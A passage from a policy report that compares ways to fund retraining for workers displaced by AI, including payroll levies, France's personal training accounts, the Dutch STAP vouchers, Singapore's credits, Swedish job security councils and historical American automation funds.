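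Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019), in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*, studied a Swedish payroll tax cut for young workers. They found no rise in young workers' pay relative to slightly older colleagues, but firms with many young employees raised pay for all their staff. A training levy covers the whole payroll, so it could slow everyone's pay rises, and a comparison between colleagues would not show the effect.

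Britain's official forecaster assumes that employer contributions have a larger effect on wages. It estimates that 76% of the burden comes out of real wages, but this includes higher prices, which reduce what wages can buy. Slides from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, split the long-run burden into 61% from wages, 15% from prices and 24% from profits. A €30,000 levy would reduce staff pay by €18,300 if wages absorbed 61% of it, but by only €4,500 if they absorbed 15%, the average from studies of contributions with no clear benefit to workers.

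The evidence doesn't justify a single figure for training levies, but it does point to a trade-off. If a government turned the levy into a personal training credit, as France has, workers might value it more and end up paying for more of it through lower wages.

### When AI shrinks the payroll

Suppose the insurer were American, paid its 100 support workers $40,000 each and replaced them with an AI service costing $1 million a year. A 0.5% levy on the support payroll would have raised $20,000 a year, but the insurer would stop paying it once the jobs were gone. A rival that kept its 100 workers would still pay the levy and help fund courses for the people the insurer dismissed.

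A firm saves $200 in levy for each job it automates, which is too little to affect whether it automates. The levy is still unfair, because the firm that automates most contributes least.

The vendor also contributes very little. One that sells £500 million of AI services in Britain and employs 100 people there on £150,000 each would have a pay bill of £15 million and owe £60,000, or about 0.01% of its sales. A supermarket chain with the same sales and a £60 million pay bill would owe £285,000. A vendor with no staff in Britain would owe nothing.

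Britain's levy revenue has so far grown, from £2,271 million in 2017-18 to £4,391 million in 2025-26, partly because wages rose while the £3 million threshold stayed fixed. If a million workers on £30,000 lost jobs at levy-paying firms and found no others, revenue would fall by £150 million a year, or about 3%. A £5,000 course for each of them would cost £5 billion, more than the levy raises in a year.

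The number of people who would need the fund is a bigger threat to it than shrinking payrolls. The fund would also lose some revenue when workers found new jobs with employers too small to pay the levy.

### Charging value added or profit instead

A government could keep charging firms that automate by basing the levy on value added, which is a firm's sales minus the goods and services it buys from other firms. Value added consists mainly of wages and profit, so replacing wages with profit doesn't reduce it.

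When the American insurer dismisses its support staff, it saves $4 million in wages and buys $1 million of AI. Its profit rises by $3 million and its value added falls by $1 million. But if competition forces it to cut premiums by $3 million, the extra profit disappears and its value added falls by the full $4 million. The table shows how the insurer's yearly bill would change under a 0.5% levy on each base.

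| Levy base | While the insurer keeps the saving | After it passes the saving to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Value added | −$5,000 | −$20,000 |
| Profit | +$15,000 | No change |

Value added is thus a better base for the levy mainly while the insurer keeps the gain. Once the gain passes to customers, they spend the $3 million elsewhere, and the levy recovers some of the revenue from the firms they buy from. A domestic AI vendor would also pay on its own value added, though most of its computing costs would count as purchases from other firms.

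Italy shows that such a tax is feasible. It has charged businesses a regional tax on value added since 1998, but since 2015 it has let them deduct the cost of permanent employees. The deduction makes keeping staff cheaper relative to buying machines and brings the tax base closer to profit.

A levy on profit fits the argument that those who gain should pay, and it is the only one of the three that would raise the insurer's bill. But profits fall sharply in recessions, companies can move them abroad, and a loss-making vendor would pay nothing. A profit levy would also differ little from a higher corporation tax rate, except that a government might reserve the money for training.

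Another fix is to keep basing the levy on payroll, but average each firm's payroll over the past five years. The insurer's bill would then fall by $4,000 a year instead of $20,000 at once, and the insurer would pay $40,000 more in total after the dismissals, or $400 for each dismissed worker. But the rule would also hurt a firm that had cut jobs because its sales had collapsed.

None of these changes would make a 0.5% levy large enough. On a $40,000 salary it raises $200 a year, so the levy on one worker's wages would take 30 years to pay for a $6,000 course.

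### Whether a dismissed worker can use the fund

The insurer's 100 support workers may have helped pay for the levy through lower wages, but in England the levy account belongs to their employer. Apprenticeship units are for existing employees, so a support worker would have to take one before she is dismissed. The insurer has little reason to pay for it unless it wants her for another role.

After dismissal, her main route into levy-funded training is to find a new employer willing to take her on as an apprentice. One advantage over a college course is that she would earn a wage while she learns. English employers can transfer part of their levy funds to other firms, so if a hospital hired some of the support workers as apprentices, the insurer could help pay for their training, though nothing obliges it to.

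A government could change the rules and buy courses for unemployed people directly. Quebec amended its law in 2016 so that its fund can train the future workforce as well as current employees. But under train-or-pay, most employers spend their 1% themselves, which leaves the fund little to spend. A common pot suits displaced workers better, since the fund doesn't owe each employer its money back. Employers in England would probably resist the change because they have come to see the account balance as theirs.

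England's current rules make older workers more expensive to hire as apprentices. A levy-paying employer that has emptied its account pays £2,500 in training fees to put a 45-year-old former support worker through a £10,000 apprenticeship, but nothing for a 24-year-old.

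## Individual learning accounts

In England, levy money goes into the employer's account, whereas an individual learning account belongs to the worker. But an account is only a way to spend money, so someone still has to fund it.

### How an account works

The body that runs the scheme adds a credit to each person's account, usually once a year. The account holder picks a course from an approved list and asks the training provider for a place. If the price is higher than the credit, the account holder or someone else pays the difference. The provider teaches the course, reports that it took place and collects its fee from the scheme. Account holders never handle the credit money, so they can't spend it on rent.

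In a true individual learning account, unused credit builds up over time and follows the worker from employer to employer. A voucher pays for a single purchase and usually expires if she doesn't use it. A savings scheme holds real money that she, and sometimes her employer, has paid in.

Suppose a worker gets €500 a year for training and doesn't use it for six years. With a true account she has €3,000 to spend, and with a yearly voucher she has €500. With a savings scheme she has whatever she could afford to put aside, which may be very little if her pay is low.

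A government pays for the credit in these accounts only when people use it, so the accounts are cheap to open, but the government can't be sure what they will cost in any given year.

### France's Compte personnel de formation

France created its Compte personnel de formation (CPF) in 2014 and at first credited workers with hours of training. A 2018 law changed the hours to euros and let people buy courses through a website and app without going through their employer. *La régulation du compte personnel de formation* (Capus, 2026), a report to the French Senate's finance committee, examines the results.

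Employees and self-employed people who work more than half-time receive €500 a year, up to a balance of €5,000. Disabled workers and those with few qualifications receive €800 a year, up to €8,000. People who work less than half-time receive proportionally less. The amounts do not depend on pay. Jobseekers can spend what they built up while working.

Employers provide most of the money for France's individual learning accounts. Those with fewer than 11 employees pay a training contribution of 0.55% of payroll, larger ones pay 1%, and most also pay an apprenticeship tax. Together these raised €10.7 billion in 2025 for France compétences, the national agency that funds training. Each month the agency sends part of the money to the Caisse des dépôts, a public financial institution, which runs the accounts and pays the training providers.

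The accounts cost about €2 billion a year, or 14% of the agency's spending. Apprenticeships cost almost five times as much. Employers' contributions have not covered the agency's total spending, and the state has made up part of the gap with grants, including €4 billion in 2022 and €1.35 billion in 2024. Taxpayers therefore share the cost with whoever bears the levy.

Because the credit is personal, workers might accept lower pay in return for it. But the credit doesn't depend on what their employer has paid, and only about 3% of account holders use it in a given year, so many may hardly think of it as part of their pay. If so, employers would bear more of the cost.

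Low take-up also keeps the scheme affordable. At the end of 2025 there were about 37 million accounts with an average balance of roughly €2,300. The state had promised €89.4 billion of training in all, but nobody has set that money aside. Capus estimates that one more percentage point of take-up would cost €850 million a year, which is what 370,000 extra users would spend if each used up the average balance. At the 2024 average course price of €1,590, they would spend about €590 million. After a wave of AI layoffs, claims would rise while employers' contributions fell.

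### What French workers buy

By the end of 2025, the scheme had approved 9.9 million course applications. About half of users are women, and more than 40% of those who used their accounts in 2025 were looking for work. About 79% were not managers, and 58% had no qualification above the baccalauréat, the school-leaving diploma. So the account has reached many people who might have struggled to get training from an employer.

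Account holders' most popular purchase by far is driving lessons. In 2025, almost 300,000 people used their accounts for an ordinary car licence, at a cost of €331.5 million. Skills assessments, in which an adviser helps someone plan a career, came second with about 92,000. English courses and forklift certificates were also popular. Only 17.4% of courses led to a full vocational or academic qualification.

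A driving licence can help a dismissed support worker reach more employers, particularly in the countryside, but people in densely populated areas were ten times as likely as rural people to use the account to get one. Among those taking driving lessons, 71% mentioned everyday life as a reason, and a fifth of all account users had no work-related goal. People may reasonably want these things, but if a fund for worker transitions paid for them, it would have less to spend on people who need a new occupation.

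Most courses are short. The average in 2024 was 66 hours, less than two weeks of full-time study. Courses leading to a full qualification averaged more than 250 hours and €2,208 in 2023, or under €9 an hour. Skills assessments cost about €105 an hour in 2025.

Only 57% of people who enrol pass, while 35% drop out and 7% fail. The pass rate is 91% for safety certificates, which some jobs require, but 39% for language and office software courses.

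About 35% of jobseekers who trained through the account were working eight or nine months later. Capus points out that nobody knows how many would have found work anyway. He concludes that the effect on careers is uncertain, though probably stronger when a course is long, leads to a certificate, or comes with career advice or employer funding.

### Why the accounts attract fraud

If a worker pays €1,500 of her own money for a worthless course, she will probably complain. If the money comes from a credit she had no other plans for, she may not bother, and a dishonest provider can offer her part of the fee to keep quiet.

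England opened an individual learning account scheme in September 2000. It offered £150 towards a course to the first million people who opened an account and added £25 of their own. Later users got a discount. People opened about 2.6 million accounts. The government made it easy for providers to register and did little to check their courses. Some providers claimed payment for training that never took place. Ministers closed the scheme in November 2001 after learning that people were offering account details for sale. In 2002 the National Audit Office reported estimated losses of £97 million to fraud and abuse, about a third of what the scheme had spent.

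France made it easy to buy courses in 2018 but did not tighten the law until the end of 2022. Some account holders took cash or gift vouchers for signing up to fictitious courses. Criminals also stole people's identities and spent their credit. Some providers sold real courses that didn't qualify for public money, or charged far more than the courses cost to run.

The Sénat's *La régulation du compte personnel de formation (CPF)* (2026), a summary of Capus's report, estimates the fraud at between €43 million and €250 million a year. The low figure counts only suspected fraud reported to the financial intelligence service in 2021. The high figure is roughly the fall in spending between 2022 and 2023, after parliament banned providers from cold-calling account holders. It includes some lawful spending, because some people had bought genuine courses as a result of those calls. The range is about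 2% to 12% of the €2.1 billion that France spent on the accounts in 2022.

France has since made fraud harder. Users must log in with a secure digital identity, and the Caisse des dépôts accepts only about 30% of providers that apply. The number of listed providers fell from 20,373 in early 2022 to 14,113 at the end of 2025. A law passed in June 2026 requires people to sit the exam at the end of their course or repay the money. The Caisse des dépôts and the labour ministry estimate that checks protected almost €104 million in 2025, though some fraudsters have moved to apprenticeships.

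These controls took years to build. A government that opened accounts quickly for people displaced by AI would have to either pay providers it hadn't checked or make workers wait.

### Charges and caps since 2024

The French government began limiting the accounts to save money and prevent abuse. Jobseekers and people who receive money from a co-funder, such as their employer, are exempt from the €100 charge and the caps.

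| Change | Year | Estimated saving in a full year |
|---|---|---|
| A €100 charge for each course | 2024 | €177 million |
| No more automatic funding for business start-up courses | 2025 | €60 million |
| Caps of €1,500 on courses for shorter certificates and €1,600 on skills assessments | 2026 | €410 million |
| Car and motorcycle licences limited to jobseekers and people with a co-funder | 2026 | €302 million |
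| Total | | €949 million |

Part of the saving comes from people training less. The number of users fell 15.8% in the year after the €100 charge began. In March 2026, the first full month of the caps, the scheme approved 78% fewer courses than in February. That comparison exaggerates the caps' effect, because people had rushed to buy courses before the rules changed. The revised 2026 budget for the accounts is €1.36 billion, about 30% less than the accounts cost in 2025.

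The charge may also have put off some of the people the scheme was meant to help. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of users who were not managers fell from 83% to 79%, and the share with no qualification above the baccalauréat from 62% to 58%. Capus suspects the charge contributed but says the link isn't established. It is plausible because €100 is a larger share of a support worker's monthly pay than of a manager's.

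The exemptions help people who have already lost their jobs. Use of the accounts fell by 26% among employees and rose by 7% among jobseekers. But the exemptions don't help a worker who wants to retrain before AI replaces her, because she is still an employee. Suppose she has €3,000 in her account and wants to learn to install solar panels, which costs €3,900 on average. While she is employed, the account pays at most €1,500, so she must pay the other €2,400 herself. After she is dismissed, it can pay €3,000, and she needs only €900. The rules therefore give her a reason to delay retraining until she has lost her job.

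### The Dutch STAP budget

The Netherlands offers clearer evidence on whether such credits help people find work. Its STAP budget ran from March 2022 to the end of 2023 and offered adults below pension age with ties to the Dutch labour market up to €1,000 a year for training. *Evaluatie en monitoring STAP-regeling* (Buiskool, de Hek and colleagues, 2025) followed recipients for up to two and a half years.

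STAP, which the state funded from its general budget, replaced a tax deduction for training costs. Funds did not accumulate from year to year, so it was closer to a voucher than a true account. Applicants enrolled on a course, then applied online with proof of enrolment. If they were successful, the benefits agency paid the provider.

The government released the money in ten rounds, first come, first served, and demand exceeded the budget every time. It paid out €288 million in total, and the average grant was around €900. Some people took time off work to wait in the online queue, which is easier for office workers than for production line workers. Of the users surveyed, 36% were dissatisfied with the application process. Unemployed people got no priority and made up 15% of users.

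Running the scheme was expensive for such small grants. The benefits agency expected to need €21.5 million a year, on top of a set-up cost of about €20 million. The yearly cost alone would have added almost 12% to the €184 million paid out in 2022.

About half of surveyed users said they would have trained even without the STAP grant, so deadweight was around 50%. Each extra course therefore cost the state about €1,800 in grants. About one user in eight would otherwise have asked an employer to pay, so STAP also displaced some employer spending. People with less education were more likely to say they wouldn't have trained without the grant.

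National statistics are less encouraging than the survey, showing that STAP raised participation in training by about as much as the old tax deduction had, or slightly less. An earlier Dutch study found that 73% to 100% of any extra money spent on the deduction went to training people would have done anyway. Users may have overestimated how much the grant changed their decision, or the statistics may be too coarse to measure the effect of such a small scheme.

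Subsidies can also push up prices. If everyone has €1,000 that they can spend only on training, a provider may charge €1,000 for a course that used to cost €800. Many STAP users did choose courses priced at almost exactly €1,000. But Buiskool and colleagues found that courses outside the scheme had also become more expensive since 2022. They found no widespread increase caused by STAP, although some large providers seem to have raised prices more for eligible courses. French officials blame the CPF for driving lessons becoming about 3% more expensive each year, but without a comparison like the Dutch one, general inflation can't be ruled out as the cause of much of the rise.

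### What happened to STAP users at work

Buiskool and colleagues measured the effect on employment by comparing people who got a grant with people who also wanted to train but applied after the money for that round had run out. Eighteen months later, about 30% of recipients who had been unemployed had a job with an employer, and nearly 90% of those who had been employed still had a job. Both rates were about the same among rejected applicants. The researchers found no significant overall difference in hours, hourly pay or monthly pay, and recipients were no more likely to have changed employer or industry.

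An interim evaluation compared unemployed users with similar unemployed people from the whole population and found that STAP raised employment by 5 percentage points. But some people in that comparison group weren't looking for work, so the users would probably have done better than them even without a course. When users were compared with people who had also applied, the effect disappeared.

Users' impressions were also misleading. About six in ten of those who found work believed the course had helped, but rejected applicants found work just as often.

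The comparison is still imperfect because the rejected applicants weren't a random group, and some had applied after the website announced the money was gone. They were slightly younger and more often unemployed, which the researchers adjusted for, but they may also have differed in ways that official records don't show. Some rejected applicants trained anyway, at their own or an employer's expense, so the results measure the effect of the grant, which could be smaller than the effect of the course. If a course raised employment by 2 percentage points but half the users would have taken it without the grant, the grant would raise employment by only 1 point.

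After two and a half years, the estimated effects were larger, but most were still not statistically significant. Employed grant recipients were about 1 percentage point more likely to have changed industry, but this result was only weakly significant. Recipients aged 25 to 35 and those with less education did more paid work than similar rejected applicants. Longer or more expensive courses raised the amount of work by about 1 to 1.5 points.

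The results for smaller groups are tentative. The researchers tested many groups, so a few differences would probably appear by chance. They also didn't know which courses the rejected applicants had wanted, and people who choose a long course may be more determined to change jobs. Even so, the overall result is disappointing for a policy of small credits. A Swiss experiment with training vouchers also found no average effect on employment or pay.

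In 2023 the Dutch government decided to end STAP to save money, after two years instead of the planned five. In its last two rounds, STAP funded only courses recognised by the education ministry. The share of courses lasting more than a year rose from 4% to 14%, and the share of users training for a different occupation rose from 42% to 47%. By then each round had a budget of only €10 million.

### Singapore's larger credit

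Singapore has gone furthest in combining a learning account with money to live on. Its government-funded SkillsFuture scheme gives citizens S$500 from the age of 25. Since 2024, those aged 40 or over have received another S$4,000. This credit doesn't expire, but they can use it only for courses that the government considers more likely to help them find work. The state also pays up to 90% of many course fees for this age group. At that rate, a S$20,000 course costs the worker S$2,000, which her credit covers.

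People aged 40 or over who take certain full-time courses can also claim a training allowance. Under the 2025 terms, it pays half their recent average earnings, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to 24 months over their lifetime. In 2026, the government added S$300 a month for approved part-time courses.

A worker who earned S$4,000 a month receives S$12,000 in allowance over a six-month course, three times the mid-career credit. The allowance fits the real cost of a transition much better than an account that pays only for lessons. But a 30-year-old support worker has the S$500 credit and cannot claim the mid-career allowance, even though AI seems to affect early-career staff most.

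A separate scheme pays people who have lost their jobs involuntarily up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work. They must have earned no more than S$5,000 a month, but they don't have to be taking a long course, so they can get help before deciding what to study. The maximum payment is a quarter of what a person on S$4,000 a month would have earned in that time.

### An account after the job has gone

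If the insurer in the first example were French and each of its 100 support workers had six years of unused credit, the workers could spend a total of €300,000 on training for any industry, even before finding a new employer.

But €3,000 is little more than a month of a support worker's old pay, and she can't spend any of it on living costs. Longer courses are the most likely to prepare her for a different occupation, but they are also the hardest for her to afford without an income.

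Credit that builds up over time also favours people with long careers. A French worker dismissed after one year has only €500, and someone who used her credit last year to prepare for AI may have nothing left. Both need at least as much help as a colleague with €5,000.

The worker may also need help choosing a course. STAP included free career advice for people with few qualifications, but only about 2% of surveyed users had taken it. The advice also didn't guarantee a training grant. A better scheme would reserve money for a course the worker and her adviser had agreed on.

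### A larger credit when someone is dismissed

A government could add money to the account on the day a worker loses her job. France already requires companies to add at least €3,000 to the account of an employee they dismiss for refusing a change in pay, hours or place of work under a company collective agreement.

If France extended that rule to every redundancy, the insurer would pay €300,000 for its 100 support workers, or 15% of the €2 million it gains in the first year. Each worker with six years of credit would then have €6,000. Nobody would have to prove that AI caused the dismissals, so payment could be quick. The charge would also be too small to make the insurer keep the jobs.

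Like a levy on past payroll, the rule would hurt firms whose sales had collapsed. It would also be easy to avoid, because the insurer could let temporary contracts run out or employ its support staff through an outside call centre. If the insurer then cancelled that contract, the call centre would owe the €3,000 per worker, while the insurer kept the savings from AI. A law could make the insurer liable for contractors' staff, but officials would have to work out which workers had been serving the insurer.

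Another problem is that the insurer could save money when workers don't use the top-up. French employers who make a voluntary top-up can set a deadline and take back whatever the worker hasn't used by then. If the insurer had the same right and only 30 of the 100 workers enrolled, its bill would fall to €90,000. The other 70 would get nothing from the top-up, including those who were too busy or discouraged to study.

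The law could let workers take unused top-up credit as cash after six months, so that it also helps people who find a job without retraining or who can't study. The scheme would then pay for less training, and the top-up would work more like redundancy pay. That is reasonable if the aim is to compensate people for losing their jobs, since training is only one way to recover.

Income support would cost more than the credit. Half pay for six months comes to €7,500 for each support worker, or €750,000 for all 100. Adding the €3,000 top-up for each worker brings the total to €1.05 million, just over half of the insurer's first-year gain. The insurer could afford that while it kept the savings from AI, but less easily once competition had forced it to cut premiums. Unemployment benefit would reduce the amount needed, though taxpayers or contributors would then pay part of the cost.

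### Top-ups from vendors

The vendor roughly breaks even on its €1 million contract, so it could not afford the same top-up. At €3,000 per worker, it would owe €300,000, or 30% of the contract, and would have to raise its price or give up the sale. A charge of 3% of the contract would add €300 to each account, enough for about 12 hours of training at the average French price in 2024.

An account makes it easy for a vendor to contribute. Outside funders can already sign an agreement with the Caisse des dépôts that sets who qualifies, which courses count and how much each person can receive. A vendor could use such an agreement to add money to the accounts of dismissed customer service workers, without setting up its own fund.

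But few organisations have volunteered. In 2025 only 17 funders had such agreements, mainly regional governments and industry training bodies. Employers added €25.6 million to accounts that year, some of it because the law required them to, and half of their top-ups were €350 or less. Since the online platform opened, account holders have paid 4.5% of the cost of courses, and all other co-funders together have paid 4.1%. Everyone Capus interviewed supported more co-funding, so the low figures suggest that support alone won't bring in much money.

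If neither deployers nor vendors paid, the state would have to. A €6,000 credit for 100,000 dismissed workers would cost €600 million if they all used it, or 44% of what France has budgeted for all its accounts in 2026. Six months at half pay would add €750 million if they had all earned €30,000 a year. Together, the two would use almost the entire budget.

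## Sectoral funds and negotiated automation funds

Employers and unions can set up a sectoral fund while they negotiate pay, without waiting for parliament to pass a new tax. Most of these funds train people for the industry they already work in. Sweden uses similar agreements to help dismissed workers find jobs in any industry. Three American agreements between the 1940s and the 1960s went further and made companies pay because new technology was ending jobs.

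### How an industry sets up a fund

If the employers' association and the unions in Dutch insurance agree that insurers will pay 0.5% of wages into a training fund, the agreement at first binds only the association's members. To stop other insurers from poaching trained staff without contributing, the two sides can ask the labour minister to extend the agreement to the whole industry. If the minister agrees, every employer in the industry has to pay into the fund (de Winter, 2022, *Sectoral training and development funds*).

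The fund is usually a foundation whose board represents both employers and unions. Opleidings- en Ontwikkelingsfonds Bouw & Infra, the training fund for Dutch construction, has the same board members as two other funds in the industry but is a separate legal body with its own annual report.

Rates vary because each industry negotiates its own. In 2009, Dutch training funds charged 0.43% of wages on average, down from 0.67% in 2005, according to Cedefop's *Training and Development Funds*. A few funds charged almost nothing, and the highest rate in 2005 was above 2.5%. Metalworking employers paid 0.625% in 2015, and their fund also supported firms that trained unemployed people (Cedefop's *Training and development fund for metal processing sector*).

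Most Dutch funds repay the employer 50% to 80% of the direct cost of a course, including some courses the employer would have bought anyway. They may also help pay apprentices' wages or certify skills that workers already have. Only a few let employees apply for money themselves. But if an industry is restructuring, employers and unions can agree to let workers claim more.

The Dutch also negotiate social plans, in which a company typically agrees to provide severance pay and other help for staff it is about to dismiss. *Cao's in Nederland 2025*, an official count of collective agreements, lists 115 social plans and 98 agreements on social funds. For the 100 support workers, a social plan would be fairer than a training fund because the insurer that cut their jobs would pay the whole cost, instead of sharing it with insurers that had kept their staff.

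### Dutch and Italian funds compared

Italy pays for its training funds with a charge that predates them, the 0.30% of pay that employers owe as part of their unemployment contributions. A law passed in December 2000 let the main employer and union confederations create the funds. An employer can have its 0.30% sent to one of them; otherwise the money goes to public training budgets. There are now 19 active funds, according to *Fondi paritetici interprofessionali per la formazione continua* (2025), a review by For.Te., one of the funds.

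Joining therefore costs an Italian employer nothing extra, which helps explain why coverage is high. Inapp, Italy's public policy research institute, estimates that about 75% of private firms with employees belong to a fund, and that these firms employ 80% to 85% of private-sector workers. Dutch funds cover only about 40% of workers.

| | Netherlands | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Negotiated by industry; 0.43% of wages on average in 2009 | 0.30% of pay, fixed by law |
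| Does the employer have a choice? | Not once the minister extends the agreement | It chooses a fund or none, but owes the money either way |
| Coverage | About 40% of workers | 80% to 85% of private-sector employees |
| Reserves | €540 million in 55 funds in 2009 | New guidelines set tighter deadlines for allocating the money |
| Main uses | Courses, apprentices' wages, certifying existing skills | Training programmes that employers and unions agree |

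Funds can cover many workers and still have little to spend. The Italian charge raised about €1.1 billion in 2023, but only 70.4% of it (€777.7 million) reached the funds, Pogliotti and Tucci (2026) report in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. That is roughly €75 a year for each employee at member firms.

The Italian funds' purposes are broad enough to include transitions. Ministero del Lavoro's *Linee Guida Fondi paritetici interprofessionali* (2026) lists continuity of employment and each person's right to lifelong learning alongside companies' competitiveness. But each programme also needs the employers' agreement, which in practice limits the funds' use for transitions.

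Reserves let funds spend more in a recession, even as their income falls. In 2006, the larger Dutch funds collected €510 million and spent €490 million. In 2009, their income fell to €461 million, but they drew on savings to spend €571 million. At that rate, a reserve of €540 million would last about five years. Italy's tighter deadlines may get money to workers sooner, but they could also leave the funds with less to spend when layoffs rise.

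### Sweden's job security councils

Sweden's job security councils specialise in helping people who are losing their jobs. The council for white-collar staff in private companies, TRR, dates from 1974, and its blue-collar counterpart, TSL, dates from 2004 (Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, 2023). Each covers many industries. Söder's *The Swedish Job Security Councils* describes the councils as a bargain between unions, which want security for their members, and employers, which want flexibility.

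Employers pay the councils about 0.3% of payroll. *The Swedish Job Security Councils*, a case study by TUAC, the committee that represents unions at the OECD, notes that this comes out of the money available for wage increases, so employers and unions have openly agreed that workers bear the cost. At that rate, the insurer's 100 support workers would together have given up €9,000 a year.

If a Swedish insurer gives a support worker notice, a council adviser can begin helping her while she is still on full pay. They go through her skills, prepare applications and look for vacancies, and she may take a short course. This basic help lasts up to 12 months. If she is still out of work when her notice ends, her collective agreement may add to her unemployment benefit. TRR's supplement has typically brought the total to about 70% of old pay for six months, but only for people over 40 with at least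 five years' service. For a long course, she can apply for a separate state grant.

Early help is one of the system's main strengths. When employers dismiss people for lack of work, help typically begins 60 to 80 days before their last day, according to *Uppföljning och analys av det grundläggande omställnings- och kompetensstödet*, a follow-up that the Swedish government agency Kammarkollegiet published in February 2026. For people on fixed-term contracts, it typically begins the day after the job ends. Many young workers are on such contracts, so some of those most exposed to AI may get help later.

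About 37,000 people a year started receiving this support between October 2022 and September 2025. Roughly half of those dismissed for lack of work were never registered as unemployed, though some of them had retired or were on sick leave. Of everyone who received support, about 70% were employed after 12 months and 75% after 24. Among those who became unemployed and later found work or began studying, the median time without work was three or four months.

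These results look good, but they don't show how much the councils contributed, because Kammarkollegiet didn't compare the people the councils helped with similar people who got no help. About 6% of those dismissed for lack of work left the support in the first week, and Kammarkollegiet suggests that some people would have managed without it.

Swedish councils can also support workers who change industries. Of the people who had worked in trade, 36% were still in trade a year later and 28% were not employed, so about 36% had moved to other industries. A fund reserved for shops and wholesalers would have had little reason to pay for those moves.

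The councils have already helped people displaced by AI. TRR's *AI:s påverkan på uppsägningar av tjänstemän under 2023–2025* (2026) analyses about 50,000 white-collar workers who came to TRR after losing their jobs. The number who came from the occupations most exposed to AI rose from 8,200 in 2023 to 11,000 in 2025, but their share of the total stayed close to 60%. They also found new jobs about as quickly as the other workers. TRR concludes that the weak economy explains most of the increase, but its advisers have seen customer service employers train an AI system alongside their staff and then gradually give it the work. TRR helps these workers regardless of why they were dismissed.

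### Sweden's grant for mid-career study

In 2022, Sweden introduced a public grant for mid-career study. It was part of a package that also gave employers more freedom to choose whom to dismiss. Applicants must have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years, and they can receive the grant for up to 44 weeks of full-time study.

The state replaces 80% of a worker's previous pay while she studies, up to SEK 21,300 a month (Fredriksson and Seim, 2024, *Vilka får omställningsstudiestödet?*). The main private-sector agreements add a top-up. A worker who earned SEK 30,000 a month could receive SEK 24,000, with SEK 21,300 from the state and SEK 2,700 from her job security council. This covers most of the pay she gives up to study, which a €3,000 learning account can't do.

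But the first two rounds of grants mostly did not reach the people who needed them. Fredriksson and Seim found that people in occupations at high risk from AI were less likely to apply. People with a higher personal risk of unemployment applied more often, but the state was less likely to approve them. An applicant whose predicted risk was 5 percentage points higher had a 12-point lower chance of approval.

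The grants also seem to have paid for study that would have happened anyway. Fredriksson and Seim compared approved and rejected applicants, whose earnings had been similar beforehand. After courses began, the share still earning a wage changed in much the same way in both groups. If the grant had persuaded many people to study, a larger share of the approved applicants should have stopped working.

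Slow decisions may explain part of this result. If a decision arrives after the course starts, someone who can't afford to give up her wages without a grant has to turn the course down, while someone with savings can go ahead. Hjortsberg (2025), in *Omställningsstudiestödet*, blames the delays on a rushed launch, missing computer systems, complicated rules and many ineligible applications. He argues that a fair evaluation has to wait until people get decisions before their courses begin, which he expected from 2025.

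*Studiestödet 2025*, a report by the Swedish student finance agency CSN, shows that 20,900 people received the grant in 2025, 68% more than the year before. They received SEK 2.3 billion in total, or about SEK 110,000 each, including optional loans. But the grant still does little for people with a basic education, as 86% of recipients were studying above upper secondary level. People from public-sector jobs made up 44% of recipients, although the budget reserves only 33% for that group.

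CSN's *Budgetunderlag 2027–2029* estimates that the agency uses only about half of the roughly SEK 7.3 billion available for the grant. CSN asked for another SEK 30 million a year for administration from 2027 because its staff still do most of the work by hand. Without that money, it expects longer queues and even lower spending. CSN also depends on Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency, to establish each applicant's income. Försäkringskassan's *Uppdrag att effektivisera processen om fastställande av årlig inkomst gällande omställningsstudiestöd* (2026) reports that the two agencies found no further cost-effective way to speed up decisions. A new fund for AI transitions could have the same problems if it had to check every applicant's work history and lost income.

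### Three American funds that charged for new technology

By the early 1940s, sound films had put thousands of American theatre musicians out of work, and radio stations and bars were playing records instead of hiring bands. In August 1942, the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records. The record company Decca settled in 1943, and its larger rivals Columbia and RCA Victor followed in November 1944. The companies agreed to pay the union a royalty on each record sold, from a quarter of a cent on the cheapest to five cents on a $2 record.

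The union used the money to hire musicians for free public concerts. The fund raised about $4.5 million, or only around $20 for each of the more than 200,000 members the union had by the late 1940s. The fund gave musicians occasional paid work but did not replace their old jobs. A 1947 law restricted company payments into union-controlled funds. After a second recording ban in 1948, the union and the companies set up a new fund under an independent trustee, which still pays for free concerts.

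In the 1950s, musicians disputed who was entitled to the money in the trust funds, because the union had directed into them some payments that recording musicians might otherwise have received. This partly turned a charge on sellers into a transfer from studio musicians to other musicians. Players in Los Angeles rebelled, and in 1958 some of them formed a rival union.

On the West Coast docks, the employers who used the machines paid. Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, the dockworkers' union let shipping and cargo-handling companies introduce machines and drop rules that required extra workers. In return, the companies paid about $29 million over the life of the agreement, mostly at $5 million a year. The two sides had first tried to measure how much labour each change saved, but this proved too complicated, so they agreed on a fixed sum.

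The companies also promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers. Those who had worked for 25 years could retire at 65 with $7,920, and others could retire early. Part of the fund was to guarantee weekly pay if work became scarce. Cargo traffic grew, so the guarantee wasn't needed. In 1966 the union divided much of the unspent money among its registered members. Casual workers and those with a lower grade of registration were left out.

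The economist Paul Hartman estimated in *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969) that the employers saved several times what they paid. Registered workers still got one of the best deals any union has made over automation, but the deal depended on growing trade. When containers spread later in the 1960s, work fell in some ports, and disputes over who should handle containers contributed to a long strike in 1971–72.

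Armour, a meatpacking company, had much less success. In 1959 it closed six plants that employed about 5,000 people. That year, it agreed with two unions to pay into an automation fund one cent for every 100 pounds of meat it shipped, up to $500,000. A committee of company and union representatives with a neutral chairman would spend the money on research, retraining and moving costs. The full amount would have been about $100 for each of the 5,000 workers.

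The committee's first large test came when Armour closed its Oklahoma City plant in 1960. Of the more than 400 people who lost their jobs, about 170 took tests for retraining, and advisers thought only about 60 would benefit. Many of the others were older or had little schooling. The next contract, in 1961, gave workers 90 days' notice of a closure, better rights to transfer to other plants and weekly payments while they waited for a transfer. George Shultz, who helped lead the committee, and Arnold Weber described its work in *Strategies for the Displaced Worker* (1966). The experience suggests that notice and another job at the same company can help older workers more than retraining.

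Of the three, only the musicians charged the companies that sold the new technology. They could do this because record companies needed them to make records. The insurer's support staff have no such power over an AI vendor, which doesn't need them to run its service. They have more power over the insurer, particularly before the AI works well, because the insurer may still need them to answer customers and correct the AI's mistakes.

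### What unions have won since 2025

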